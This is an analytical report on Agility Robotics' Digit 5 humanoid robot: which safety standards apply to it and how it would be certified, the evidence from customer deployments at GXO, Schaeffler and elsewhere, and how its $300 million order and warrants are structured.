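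Agility Robotics also limits where Digit 5 will work and how close people should get to it. It chose factories and warehouses partly because it can make assumptions about the people and space there, and check them. It can expect workers, unlike shoppers or children, to learn to keep their distance and recognise the robot's signals. Agility accepts that robots serving the public will need far more advanced safety technology and stronger evidence. Its design also relies on keeping people and robots apart, so Digit 5 doesn't have to be harmless to touch.

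This reply is fairly convincing when the robot detects someone early and has time to sit, but weaker when the robot breaks down. If a knee motor fails while a worker is a metre and a half away, Digit 5 may not have time to sit, even if it has tracked the worker well.

The risk then depends on how often the robot falls. Agility's 65,000 hours of operation are useful evidence here, because a robot can fall whether or not anyone is near it. A count of the falls in those hours, with their causes, would answer the objection better than the launch video does. Agility would still need a separate count for Digit 5, because it has new legs and weighs about twice as much.

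## Which safety standards apply and whether Digit 5 meets them

Agility designed Digit 5 to work near people without barriers, but there is no public evidence yet that an outside body has certified it for that. The robot also cannot conform to the international standard for machines that have to balance, because that standard is still a draft.

News reports often treat a design goal, an outside assessment and conformity with a standard as the same thing. For example, *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker* (Rojas, 2026) described Digit as moving totes without needing a safety cage, although the robots at customers' sites at the time worked inside cages.

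### What Agility claims for Digit 5

Agility's firmest claim is that it designed the robot for cooperatively safe work. In its safety account, the company calls cooperative safety a "designation", although no outside body awards it.

In June 2026 NVIDIA announced that Agility would take Digit's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity through NVIDIA's Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab "before final third-party certification". The lab prepares products for certifiers such as TÜV Rheinland, UL Solutions and exida, according to Ynetnews' *Nvidia unveils end-to-end safety system for robotics and physical AI*. NVIDIA says the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) has accredited the programme. But NVIDIA also makes the computer that runs Digit 5's detection software, and Demaitre lists the company among Agility's investors, so a certificate from one of the outside bodies would be much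 stronger evidence than a pass from the lab.

The lab will check Digit against IEC 61508, which covers the safety of electronic control systems; ISO 13849, which defines the performance levels; and ISO/IEC TR 5469, which covers AI in safety functions. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives guidance but sets no requirements that a product can pass or fail. Agility is contributing to a more formal document on the same subject, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The rules are therefore least developed for the software that recognises people, which is the part of Digit 5 that matters most for work without barriers.

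Agility claims that its earlier robots conform to published standards, but this is its own statement rather than a certificate. Agility Robotics' *While others build prototypes, Digit is safely at work* lists six standards that the company built Digit to comply with, including ISO 10218 for industrial robots and R15.08 for mobile ones. For Digit 5, Agility says only, in its safety account, that it considers existing and emerging standards from the earliest phases of a design.

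The best outside evidence also concerns an earlier Digit, which passed a field evaluation at an e-commerce fulfilment site, according to Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype*. A laboratory recognised by OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, carried out the evaluation. In such evaluations, inspectors visit the site and look for mechanical hazards, electric shock risks and dangers to people who interact with the machine. Passing allowed Agility to move Digit from putwalls, the shelving used to sort items into orders, to recycling empty totes.

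Agility then called Digit a "regulatory-approved asset", which overstates the result. OSHA recognises the laboratory but did not approve the robot, and Agility acknowledges that these evaluations apply only to the site inspected. Because Agility kept its deployed robots behind barriers, the pass is also little evidence of how safe a Digit is without them.

### Where the existing standards stop

Some safety standards apply to almost any machine. For example, ISO 12100 explains how to assess risk, and ISO 13849 specifies how reliable a safety control must be. Others, known as type C standards, set detailed requirements for one class of machine. Digit 5 does not fit fully into any class that already has a type C standard.

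The proposal for a new standard, which the UK's Manufacturing Technologies Association published for comment in MTA's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, explains the gap:

| Standard | What it covers | Why it is not enough for Digit 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, Parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots and their integration | Does not address the risks of a robot that moves around |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Excludes robots that have to balance |
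| ISO 13482 | Service robots | Does not address industrial sites |

ISO (2025) published the current edition of ISO 10218-1 on 5 February 2025, so the gap is not simply due to an old text. Part 1 treats the robot as what ISO calls "an incomplete machine", because an arm has no definite job until somebody adds a gripper and gives it a task. Part 2 covers the finished application. Much of this is useful for Digit 5's arms, which can trap a hand against a shelf like any industrial arm, but not for its legs.

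The US standard R15.08 comes closer. Its first part (ANSI/RIA, 2020) describes the basic hazards of industrial mobile robots and sets requirements to eliminate or reduce them. The group behind R15.08 is now preparing a technical report, TR R15.108, on robots that have to balance, which suggests that its members consider the existing text insufficient for these robots. ISO is also drafting a standard for industrial mobile robots, but the draft excludes balancing robots and refers to ISO 25785-1 for them.

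### The standard being written for robots that balance

ISO 25785-1 will cover industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which ISO defines as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They can have any number of legs, wheels or arms, so the standard will apply to four-legged inspection robots and two-wheeled balancing robots as well as Digit. It will cover all significant hazards when the robots are used as intended or misused in ways the maker could reasonably foresee.

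The standard will cover only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It will exclude retail stores and homes, as well as robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator. It will also leave out some hazards that Digit's customers could face, including those of working in freezers, around explosive dust, under special hygiene rules or with dangerous loads such as acids or molten metal. A frozen-food warehouse would therefore need a further safety case even for a robot that fully met the standard.

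Agility proposed the standard, according to Automation World, which gives the number as 25875. Working Group 12 of ISO's robotics committee, TC 299, is drafting it, and Agility says it is contributing to projects there and leading some. Agility's Melonee Wise said the proposal avoided the word "humanoid" because people disagree about whether a humanoid needs legs or two arms.

The draft has moved fairly quickly. UK experts could comment on the proposal until 12 April 2025, and on 21 June ISO recorded that the comment period for the working draft had ended (stage 20.60). By June 2026 the draft had reached stage 30.20, when committee members review it. National standards bodies still have to vote on a later version before ISO can publish the standard.

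In July 2025, Automation World reported that a new ISO standard usually takes three years and that this one should be finished within four, which suggests publication between mid-2028 and mid-2029. Agility plans to make Digit 5 generally available at the end of 2027, so the first customers will probably have to approve it before the standard is finished. Wise said the timetable would not hold back Agility's work on taking Digit out of its workcell. *Agility's New Digit 5 Robot Has $300M in Orders* (Abdullahi, 2026) lists the unfinished standards among the obstacles to selling the robot at scale.

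Part 1 covers only the robot. ISO plans a separate Part 2 on integrating such robots into a particular application, which involves many of the decisions about walkways, corners and speeds. Customers may wait longer for Part 2 than for Part 1.

### How a customer would approve the robot

A missing standard doesn't make Digit 5 illegal to use in the United States. ISO and ANSI standards are voluntary, and OSHA has no specific standard for robots. Its General Duty Clause requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards, and employers still have that duty if the robot has a certificate.

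Approval would start with a description of the job, because a robot that is acceptable in one aisle can be dangerous in another. The customer and the integrator (the company that fits the robot into the site) would record the robot's route, loads and hours, and everyone who might come near it, including cleaners and visitors. Under a robots-as-a-service (RaaS) contract, Agility might do much of the integration itself.

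They would then list what could go wrong and how badly it could hurt someone. ISO 13849 offers a method for turning that judgement into a required performance level. It asks whether the injury could be serious, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. A fall by a 129-kilogram robot could clearly cause a serious injury, so the answer depends on the other two questions:

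| Where Digit 5 works | Exposure | Chance of getting out of the way | Required level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle that staff rarely enter, with room to step aside | Low | Good | c |
| Narrow aisle that staff rarely enter | Low | Poor | d |
| Busy aisle with room to step aside | High | Good | d |
| Busy, narrow aisle | High | Poor | e |

Digit 4's safety controller reaches level d. Level e allows a tenth as many dangerous failures, or less than one a year in a fleet of 1,000. If Digit 5's complete system for detecting people and stopping reaches only level d, a customer with a busy, narrow aisle would normally have to change the aisle or keep the barriers. ISO 13849 allows a lower level where the hazardous event can be shown to be unlikely. A type C standard such as ISO 25785-1 could also set the level directly, so that each site would not have to decide it separately.

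The integrator would next reduce the risks, starting with the layout. Moving a walkway away from the robot's route protects people better than a warning sign does. The integrator would then make the robot walk more slowly and add cameras at blind corners, and after that provide training. The handheld stop control that Koetsier describes adds some protection, but it is a poor substitute for automatic detection because a manager has to press the button.

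The integrator needs evidence from Agility for all of this: the stopping distance with and without a load, the performance level of each safety function, how often the software misses a person, and the conditions in which Agility tested it. A certificate for the robot would mean that each customer didn't have to recheck these figures, but it wouldn't show that the robot suits a particular building. The integrator would still have to test the robot there, for instance by moving a dummy out from behind a rack or by covering a camera.

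An outside laboratory could then inspect the installation, as one did for the earlier Digit. The employer would have to train staff, investigate near misses and repeat the assessment whenever the racks, routes or software changed. This is a lot of work for a pilot with three robots, but more worthwhile if the customer can reuse most of the assessment at its other sites.

### What changes in Europe in January 2027

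Agility plans to expand in Europe from early 2027, Claims Journal reported. Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the EU's Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027 and applies to each machine that a maker places on the market from that day. Because Agility plans to offer early access to Digit 5 in the first half of that year, nearly all of the Digit 5s it sells in Europe will probably come under the new rules.

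The regulation is binding, unlike an ISO standard. A maker must assess the risks, compile a technical file, declare that the machine conforms and attach the CE mark. Autonomous mobile machines must either work in an enclosed zone or carry devices that detect people and obstacles. A Digit 4 in a workcell fits the first option, while Digit 5 is meant to fit the second. A supervisor must also be able to stop the machine remotely, and its safety functions must withstand tampering, including through a network.

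Makers can assess most machines themselves, but the regulation requires an independent assessment when a safety function depends on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". A notified body, an organisation authorised by an EU country to do such assessments, must carry it out. Digit 5 uses machine learning to detect people, but it is unclear whether this counts as "self-evolving". Agility could argue that a model trained in advance and then frozen does not evolve in use. A regulator could reply that the model's behaviour still comes from learning, and that Agility intends to correct it as new conditions arise. If the regulator's view prevailed, Agility would need a notified body's approval before selling the robot in Europe for barrier-free work.

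A European version of ISO 25785-1 would make it easier to show that Digit 5 conforms to the regulation. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* lists the project's start date as 9 January 2026 and its planned number as prEN ISO 25785-1. If the European Commission lists the finished standard under the regulation, authorities will presume that a robot built to the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. Until then, Agility has to show conformity directly against the regulation.

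### A maker that helps write its own standard

Agility has a good claim to a seat on the committee because few companies have run two-legged robots in factories for thousands of hours. Without such companies, the committee would have to guess how these robots fail. Shelton, Agility's co-founder and chairman, told US senators in *Statement before the Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness* (2026) that starting in controlled workplaces had let Agility and partners such as Boston Dynamics develop "responsible, industry-led safety standards". Agility also argues that a consensus standard draws on more experience than any one company's private rules.

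But Agility also has a lot to gain from the result. Hurst told investors in June that safety was "the biggest blocker to adoption", so a standard that allowed barrier-free work and that Digit 5 could meet would remove the main obstacle to the company's sales. The standard could be too lenient, such as by allowing robots to fail to detect people at a rate that current software can already meet, or it could be strict in ways that mostly hurt competitors. In the same testimony Shelton warned senators about a Chinese humanoid on sale in the US for less than $20,000, and an expensive certification process would be harder on the maker of a cheap robot than on Agility.

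ISO's procedure limits this influence because national committees comment and vote on drafts, and rival makers can take part. It works less well if the makers would all benefit from lenient rules and are the only ones with data. Publishing the data would help more than keeping Agility off the committee, because outside experts could then compare Digit's rates of falls and missed detections with any limits the draft proposes. Shelton himself said the industry owes the public "a solid safety argument backed by data".

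### Is Digit 5 the first?

Agility told GeekWire that Digit 5 will be the first cooperatively safe humanoid. The claim is hard to test because nobody has certified a robot as cooperatively safe.

Digit 5 is not the first humanoid offered for use around people without a fence. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a soft-covered home robot that weighs about 30 kilograms. Boston Dynamics says Atlas, which is much closer than NEO to Digit 5 in size and purpose, can detect people and work without fencing. Figure AI is also working on safety standards for humanoids, according to heise.

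Agility responds that a robot can work without a barrier and still be unsafe. In its safety account, it criticises companies whose robots bump into or strike people in public demonstrations, and concludes that they have not made safety a priority. The distinction is fair, but it also applies to Digit 5, because a launch video can't establish that a robot is safe. Agility could still be the first to obtain independent certification for a full-size industrial humanoid that works without barriers. Atlas seems to be the closest competitor for that certification.

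## What Digit has done at customers' sites

Digit 5 had no record at customers' sites when Agility launched it, so the main evidence about how it will perform is the work of earlier Digits. Agility usually cites two totals for that work, 65,000 hours of operation and 100,000 totes moved at one warehouse. Neither measures how much one robot does in an hour.

### What counts as an hour of operation

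In the merger announcement that I-Connect007 published in June 2026, Agility reported more than 65,000 hours "through deployment commitments across nine customer facilities". A commitment can cover a facility where no robot has started work, so robots may not have worked at all nine. By September, The Robot Report had shortened the claim to operating hours across nine customer sites, which suggests that robots had worked at all of them.

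EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* adds that the total of nine sites covers both Agility's commercial work and its customer programmes. It therefore probably includes pilots, where Digit is not a normal part of the operation.

"Operation" is also vague. It could mean the time a robot spends moving goods, the time it is ready to move them, or all the time it is switched on. These times can differ a lot for a robot that waits for other machines to bring it work.

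Even on the most generous reading, 65,000 hours is modest experience. A Digit 4 working its maximum of 16 hours a day would work 5,840 hours a year, so 11 robots could reach the total in about a year. New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026) estimates that about 75 Digits exist worldwide, plausibly between 40 and 150. New Market Pitch sells market research and its range is wide, but if 75 is roughly right, the average robot has worked about 870 hours, or about 108 eight-hour shifts.

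Agility had expected a much larger fleet by now. In July 2024, Goldman reported that the company would roll out hundreds of Digits and planned thousands for the following year, with a goal of 10,000.

The published total has also not changed. Agility reported more than 65,000 hours in June 2026, and MoveTheNeedle.news still gave 65,000 in November. If 75 robots had each worked one shift every weekday over those roughly 20 weeks, they would have added about 60,000 hours and nearly doubled the total. Either far fewer robots work regularly or Agility has not updated the number.

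### GXO's warehouse in Georgia

The best-documented site is the warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, that GXO runs for the womenswear brand SPANX. GXO says the warehouse handles online orders and deliveries to shops, and in 2023 the company announced a proof-of-concept pilot with Digit there. Transport Topics' *GXO Logistics Testing Humanoid Robot at Georgia Facility* described the robot at this stage as "a little slow" at putting clothing on a conveyor belt.

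The pilot led to the paid contract of June 2024. GXO called it the industry's first formal commercial use of humanoid robots, and the first under a RaaS agreement. Robotics 24/7's *GXO signs multi-year agreement for use of humanoid robots from Agility Robotics* reported that a "small fleet" of Digits was already at work. The companies planned to look for more jobs for Digit and to use more of the robots over time, but Agility's October 2026 slides listed only three at GXO.

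Digit moves totes from wheeled robots to the conveyor. Arc, Agility's cloud software for managing Digits, coordinates the handovers between machines. Agility says staff also use Arc to map the building, define the robot's workflow and resolve problems.

The coordination matters because one machine can delay the others. If the mobile robots arrive together, they queue in front of Digit, and if they arrive late, Digit stands idle. When the conveyor is full, Digit has nowhere to put the tote it is holding. A faster Digit would move no more totes unless the warehouse also sent it more.

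Digit's duties at the site have grown somewhat since the contract began. Robotics & Automation News (2025) reported in November that Digit moved totes on and off mobile robots, loaded items onto conveyors and stacked containers.

### One hundred thousand totes

That November, Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* announced that the robot had passed that total at Flowery Branch. The company argued that a robot must perform through thousands of cycles and changing conditions before a warehouse can depend on it. The total is good evidence that Digit can do this job repeatedly in a real warehouse, which few other humanoids have done.

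It also gives a rough idea of the pace. New Market Pitch counts the totes from June 2024, and Robotics 24/7's *Agility Robotics, GXO sign multi-year humanoid deployment agreement* (2024) reported the contract on 27 June. From then until the announcement was roughly 510 days:

100,000 totes ÷ 510 days ≈ 196 totes a day

If the warehouse used Digit only on weekdays, the average would be about 275 totes per working day.

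Neither number is a robot's speed, because Agility has not disclosed how many robots shared the work or how long they ran each day. The same 196 totes could come from one robot working quickly for a short time or from several that spent most of the day waiting:

| Robots at work | Hours a day for each | Totes per robot per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 65 |
| 1 | 8 | 25 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 16 | 4 |

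The rate in the first row is close to the 66 totes an hour that Digit moved in its 2025 demonstration. In the third row, each robot moves about one tote every seven minutes. That would be a poor result if totes were always waiting, but a good one if the mobile robots brought only eight an hour.

An average over 510 days also hides any improvement. A new installation usually starts slowly while engineers fix faults and staff learn to work with it. Suppose Digit moved 100 totes a day for the first 255 days and 292 a day for the rest. The total would still be about 100,000, but the later rate would be a much better guide to how many totes Digit moves for GXO now. Clothing sales are also seasonal, so the daily count could differ widely between a busy December and a quiet February even if the robot never changed.

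At the demonstration's speed, moving 100,000 totes takes about 1,500 hours. Three robots switched on around the clock for the same 510 days would log about 36,700 hours. If Agility counts all the time its robots are switched on as operating hours, a few robots that mostly stand and wait could account for much of the 65,000.

Digit's reported accuracy of about 98% is similarly hard to use without a definition. If it means that Digit handled 98 of every 100 totes without an error, it made errors with about 2,000 of the 100,000, or about four a day. That would be a serious problem if Digit dropped those totes, especially near people, but it would hardly matter if Digit failed to grip them at the first try and then picked them up. The most useful figure would be how often a person had to step in, because a robot that needs help four times a day still needs someone nearby.

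Like the public figure for hours, the public tote count has not changed since. EconoTimes still gave 100,000 in October 2026, as did 商傳媒's *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026) on 30 November. At the earlier average, Digit would have passed 170,000 by then. With a new total from Agility, customers could calculate the average for the second year and see whether the robot's output had risen.

### Schaeffler, Toyota and the other customers

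Agility's merger announcement describes Digit as "commercially deployed" at GXO, Toyota Motor Manufacturing Canada, the auto-parts maker Schaeffler, and the Latin American online retailer Mercado Libre. According to The Robot Report, the work at the last three includes machine tending and sorting.

New Market Pitch is more cautious and considers only two sites publicly verified as live operations with heavy use: GXO's in Flowery Branch, and Schaeffler's factory in Cheraw, South Carolina, where it says Digit has worked eight-hour shifts every day since early 2025. It puts every other customer at an earlier stage, such as a pilot.

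| Customer | What Digit does or will do there | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GXO, Georgia | Moves totes from mobile robots to conveyors | Paid contract since June 2024 |
| GXO, North Carolina and Tennessee | Online orders and routine material handling | Planned for early 2027 |
| Schaeffler, South Carolina | Factory work in eight-hour shifts | Live since early 2025, according to New Market Pitch |
| Toyota Motor Manufacturing Canada | Repetitive factory work | In use in June 2026, according to Agility; probably at an early stage |
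| Mercado Libre | Repetitive warehouse work | In use in June 2026, according to Agility; probably at an early stage |
| AGCO, a maker of farm machinery | Pilot | Planned for 2027 |
| Amazon | Moved totes in several pilots | Apparently inactive in June 2026 |

Agility and New Market Pitch may both be right, because "commercially deployed" can describe a single robot that a customer pays to try out. A company might sign a paid agreement, install one Digit and spend six months deciding whether to keep it, and Agility would have a paying customer from the first day. None of the companies in the table is publicly known to have placed Agility's 1,000-robot order.

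Schaeffler may be the more instructive site for Digit 5, because Agility wants the new robot to do more factory work. If Digit has worked there every weekday since early 2025, one robot on that schedule would have logged about 2,600 hours by mid-2026, a longer test of endurance than any demonstration. But there is no public total for Schaeffler's site like GXO's 100,000 totes, so we can't estimate how much work Digit has done there.

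The two sites probably don't account for most of Agility's 65,000 hours unless the company counts waiting time. Three robots at GXO working one shift every weekday from June 2024 to June 2026 would have logged about 12,500 hours. One robot at Schaeffler would raise the total to about 15,000, less than a quarter of Agility's figure. The rest would have to come from longer shifts, more robots or sites with less public information. A breakdown by site would show how many hours these two contributed and whether the total comes from a few long deployments or many short trials. Long deployments are better evidence of how the robots wear.

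### What happened at Amazon

Amazon, already an investor in Agility, began testing Digit in October 2023, Robotics 24/7 reported in *Agility Robotics Expands Amazon Relationship With Digit Testing* (2023). The robot was meant to help warehouse workers with repetitive tote handling. GeekWire watched one of the pilots that year at a warehouse in Sumner, Washington.

The pilots seem to have ended by June 2026, when the list of current users that Agility gave GeekWire did not include Amazon. The following month, Begeek's *Agility Robotics défie Tesla avec son hub géant à Fremont* (2026) included Amazon among the customers Agility cites. The simplest explanation is that Agility still mentions Amazon as a past user of Digit.

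Agility ties Amazon's return to a robot that can work without barriers. That explanation is plausible because people and machines cross paths in many parts of a large fulfilment centre. But Amazon could also have found Digit 4 too slow or too expensive, or had other machines that moved totes more cheaply, and Agility would have little reason to say so.

The end of a pilot is weak evidence of failure, because companies often stop pilots once they have learned what they wanted to. But Amazon owned a stake in Agility, had warehouses full of totes and tried Digit several times, all without a lasting deployment that Agility could point to in 2026. That counts against Digit 4 as a product, though less clearly against Digit 5. An Amazon order for Digit 5 would support Agility's explanation, particularly if the robots worked in areas that people also use.

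### GXO's robots have not paid off yet

GXO has used Digit longer than any other customer with a public record, so its view of the economics deserves a lot of weight. On 5 August 2026, an analyst asked Patrick Kelleher, GXO's chief executive, how many of the 20,000 robots in GXO's network that year would be humanoids. Kelleher answered, "In production, zero will be humanoids this year," according to the transcript of GXO's *Second quarter 2026 earnings call* (2026). He said that GXO had not yet earned a return on its investment in humanoids and was "a couple of years away" from one.

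GXO's statement that no humanoid was in production covers every humanoid it has tried, including Digit at Flowery Branch. The site that Agility presents as its leading commercial deployment is therefore still a pilot by GXO's count. GXO pays for the robots there, but it seems to reserve "production" for machines that it can deploy as a standard part of its warehouse service and expect to profit from.

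In the transcript, Kelleher also says that GXO had done 45 humanoid pilots, and FreightWaves' *North America becomes GXO’s fastest-growing market in Q2, topping $782M* repeated the number. The 45 may be a transcription error for "four, five". Later that month, *Better robot hands, not Olympic-level humanoids, are what businesses really need* (Brady, 2026) reported that GXO was running pilots with five humanoid makers and planned another in Europe, which closely matches what Kelleher had told the analysts. If 45 is correct, GXO has run about nine pilots per maker, and its disappointing returns are based on much broader experience than four or five pilots would provide.

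### Why GXO is adding two more sites

In October 2026, less than three months after Kelleher's answer, GXO and Agility announced that they would deploy Digit at two more warehouses, in Statesville, North Carolina, and Lebanon, Tennessee. EconoTimes reported that the companies expect to start with Digit 4 in early 2027 and switch to Digit 5 once it is commercially available, though they have not set a date for the switch. 商傳媒 wrongly lists the two states among the places where GXO has used Digit since 2023.

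Expanding a project that hasn't paid off can be sensible. GXO has to prepare each site for robots, and much of this work costs about the same for three robots as for 30. If it costs $300,000, for example, that is $100,000 per robot in a pilot of three but $10,000 per robot in a fleet of 30. A pilot can therefore lose money even if the same robot would be profitable in larger numbers. GXO can also reuse some of what it learned in Georgia, so new sites should be cheaper to set up.

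The timing also fits, since a couple of years from August 2026 is mid-2028, which leaves GXO about 18 months to learn from the new sites. If Agility keeps to its schedule, Digit 5 will have been generally available for about six of those months. The RaaS contract also limits the risk of starting with Digit 4, because Agility owns the robots and GXO won't be left with outdated machines when Digit 5 arrives. GXO may still have to pay to build workcells for Digit 4 and later remove them, which it could avoid by waiting.

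GXO has other reasons to continue. Kelleher told Brady that a quarter of GXO's warehouse workers leave each year and that the company can't find enough people. A robot that costs more per tote than a worker can still be useful in a job that stays vacant. GXO also sells its customers expertise in automation, and Kelleher described the company as "the living lab". A humanoid pilot may therefore help GXO win business before the robot makes any money in the warehouse.

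GXO has little room for an expensive mistake, however. Kelleher put its operating profit at 3.5% to 4% of revenue. At that margin, a warehouse that brings in $10 million a year makes at most $400,000, and robots that cost $200,000 a year more than they save would take at least half of that. This is a good reason to keep fleets small until the robots save more than they cost.

The expansion is therefore fairly good evidence that GXO expects Digit to become useful, but poor evidence that it already pays for itself. It covers two of GXO's more than 970 warehouses, and the companies have not disclosed how many robots they will install, what GXO will pay or how much it hopes to save. The timing also suited Agility, whose shares began trading on Nasdaq about ten days after EconoTimes reported the expansion. The number of robots at the two sites at the end of 2027 will be more informative than the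 announcement, especially if GXO adds more after trying Digit 5.

### GXO is also testing Digit's rivals

Digit is competing with several other humanoids, some of them on wheels, for work in GXO's warehouses. Kelleher told Brady that he wants a robot strong enough to unload a truck and dexterous enough to sort lipstick, and that much of GXO's work with its partners is on robot hands. Moving totes, Digit's main job so far, takes strength and balance but little dexterity. Agility's optional five-fingered hand for Digit 5 is meant for the kind of work Kelleher describes, but Digit's record with totes does little to predict how well Digit 5 will do that work.

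In November, GXO announced a much larger plan with Apptronik, which makes the Apollo humanoid. The two companies have worked together since 2024, and GXO intends to introduce up to 1,000 Apollos over four years, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Trials in working warehouses will start in 2027 and include picking, packing, sorting and moving totes. The first deployment would follow in North America late that year.

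The 1,000 robots depend on Apollo meeting productivity, safety and operational targets that the two companies will agree on. 商傳媒 describes the agreement as a letter of intent, so GXO has not placed a firm order. Apollo also lacks a public record comparable to Digit's 100,000 totes.

商傳媒 reports that in tests of tasks such as kitting (gathering the items that belong together), Apollo worked at 96% of the human benchmark. 商傳媒 got the figure second-hand, and a test is easier than months of routine work. But the same measurement would be very useful for Digit, because customers could compare it with the output of their own staff, which they can't do with a total number of totes.

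GXO has worked with Digit for three years but evidently does not see that as a reason to commit to Agility. If Apollo meets its targets, GXO will be able to put it into warehouses in late 2027, around the time Agility plans to make Digit 5 generally available. This is not enough to conclude that GXO prefers Apollo. The company named a maximum for one robot and no number for the other, and it is paying to keep Digit at work while Apollo is still in trials.

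## What the $300 million in orders consists of

Agility's $300 million in orders is a single robots-as-a-service (RaaS) contract for about 1,000 Digit 5s, with a customer Agility has not named. The customer takes the robots in batches, and before each new batch Agility has to show that Digit 5 can do a particular job fast enough.

Agility described the terms of the order in a footnote to its merger filings, then gave more detail at an investor day on 6 October 2026. *Agility Robotics: The $8,500 Question* (Sankar, 2026) quotes the footnote, while *人形机器人的第一份公账* (钛媒体, 2026), a Chinese commentary, draws on both the filings and the investor day.

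| Term | What Agility has disclosed |
|---|---|
| Customer | One, unnamed, a related party |
| Robots | About 1,000 Digit 5s |
| Payment | Three-year RaaS contract |
| Period | Service spread over about four years |
| Release | A new batch for each use case (a defined job) that Digit 5 can do |
| Speed | A throughput target for each use case, agreed with the customer |
| Other conditions | Contractual milestones, product features or specifications |
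| Equity for the customer | 453 warrants per robot, 453,000 in all |
| Value | More than $300 million, as of May 2026 |

### One customer and a $306 million check

News reports differ on whether the whole sum comes from this customer. Abdullahi wrote the day after the launch that the figure was "heavily concentrated" in one agreement, so smaller buyers may account for the rest. Crowe, who worked from the Form S-4 (the registration statement for the merger), attributed all of it to one customer.

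The footnote supports Crowe, because in it Agility ties the orders to 1,000 robots under a single three-year contract. The sum also matches what those robots would bring in at Agility's list price of $8,500 a month:

1,000 robots × $8,500 × 36 months = $306 million

If other customers had ordered 50 more robots on the same terms, the total would have been $321 million, and Agility would probably have announced that figure.

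The calculation checks whether the figures are consistent but does not establish the contract price. It leaves out the deployment fee, which would add $25 million at the list price of about $25,000 per robot. The customer may also have a discount. If the $300 million includes deployment fees, a monthly rate of about $7,640, which is 10% below the list monthly rate, would be enough to reach that total.

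The order also seems to be separate from the Digits Agility has placed with its better-known customers, unless one of them is the unnamed customer. Toyota Motor Manufacturing Canada has contracted for seven, according to Nexithon Technologies. *Humanoid robot deployment expands to two more GXO warehouses* (Peachey, 2026) reported GXO's expansion in late October, five months after the date of the order figure.

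The order comes from a single customer, so Agility could lose all of it if that customer changed its strategy. If ten companies had ordered 100 robots each, Agility could lose one of them and keep 90% of the total.

### How the customer releases each batch

Under the terms that 钛媒体 describes, each use case releases a batch of robots once Digit 5 performs it at the agreed throughput. Throughput is the amount of work a robot does per hour, such as the number of boxes it takes off a pallet.

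The two companies have to agree on a separate target for each use case, which suggests some targets were still open in October. A higher target would better protect the customer from slow robots but would delay Agility's deliveries. How they measure throughput matters almost as much, because at GXO's warehouse Digit can move only as many totes as other machines bring it. A fair test would have to keep the robot supplied with work.

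The footnote's wording about features and specifications is broader and could cover Digit 5's load, working hours or ability to work without barriers. If the contract requires barrier-free work, the certification Agility still needs could delay every batch, including those for jobs the robot already does well.

The three-year contract is consistent with four years of service if each robot works for three years and Agility deploys the robots over about 12 months, so that the last robot starts and finishes a year after the first. The contract could instead end for all the robots three years after it starts, and robots that arrived late would bring in less revenue. If deliveries were spread evenly over the first year, the average robot would then work for 30 months and the total would be $255 million. The match with $306 million therefore favours three full years for each robot.

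### What happens if Digit 5 can do only some of the jobs

The batch sizes are not public, so this example assumes the contract releases 400 robots for unloading pallets, 300 for loading machines and 300 for sorting parts. It also assumes that Digit 5 passes the pallet test at the start and the machine test two years later, but never sorts parts fast enough. Each robot brings in the list price, and all service ends after four years.

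| Use case | Robots | Months of service | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unloading pallets | 400 | 36 | $122.4 million |
| Loading machines | 300 | 24 | $61.2 million |
| Sorting parts | 0 of 300 | 0 | $0 |
| Total | 700 of 1,000 | | $183.6 million |

Agility would deploy 70% of the robots but collect only 60% of the $306 million, because the machine-loading robots would start too late to complete three years. If the contract still gave those robots the full three years, revenue would rise to $214.2 million, but the last of it would arrive in the fifth year.

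Narrowly missing a performance target could cost Agility as much as missing it by a wide margin. If the target for sorting were 60 parts a minute and Digit 5 managed 55, the customer could refuse all 300 robots. The two companies would probably negotiate, and the customer might accept the slower robots for a lower fee. Agility would then have deployed all the robots it announced but earn less than $300 million.

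### What the warrants are worth

A warrant is a right to buy a company's shares at a set price. Each time Agility deploys a robot, 453 of the customer's warrants vest, meaning the customer can use them. In the example with 700 robots, 317,100 warrants would vest.

According to 智东西's *美国人形机器人第一股要来了！去年营收1195万，估值167亿元* (2026), Agility must issue the warrants if the customer orders at least 1,000 robots. If that describes the clause exactly, the customer may not have ordered 1,000 yet, and it might receive no warrants if it orders fewer.

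Neither 智东西 nor 钛媒体 gives the exercise price, the amount the customer must pay for each share, or explains how the merger converts the warrants. The number 453,000 appeared in a pre-merger filing, so it probably refers to shares in the old private company. In such mergers, old shares normally become listed shares at a fixed ratio, and warrants follow the same ratio. If the ratio were five, a warrant to buy one old share for $20 would become a right to buy five listed shares for $4 each. The conversion would leave the warrant's value unchanged, but nobody can calculate that value without the ratio.

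Agility's shares closed at $11.51 on their first day of trading, Nexithon Technologies reported, compared with the $10 that Rojas gives as the price in the merger. At the closing price, the 453,000 warrants would have been worth roughly the following if the customer could have used them all that day:

| Exercise price per listed share | One listed share per warrant | Ten listed shares per warrant |
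|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | $5.2 million | $52 million |
| $10 | $0.7 million | $6.8 million |

The ratios and exercise prices are only examples. Warrants with several years left are worth more than the table shows, especially those in the second row, because the share price may rise before the customer has to decide whether to exercise them.

If the warrants are worth $5.2 million, they would be a small incentive equal to about 18 days of fees for each robot, but at $52 million they would amount to a 17% discount on the contract.

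### Why the warrants reduce revenue

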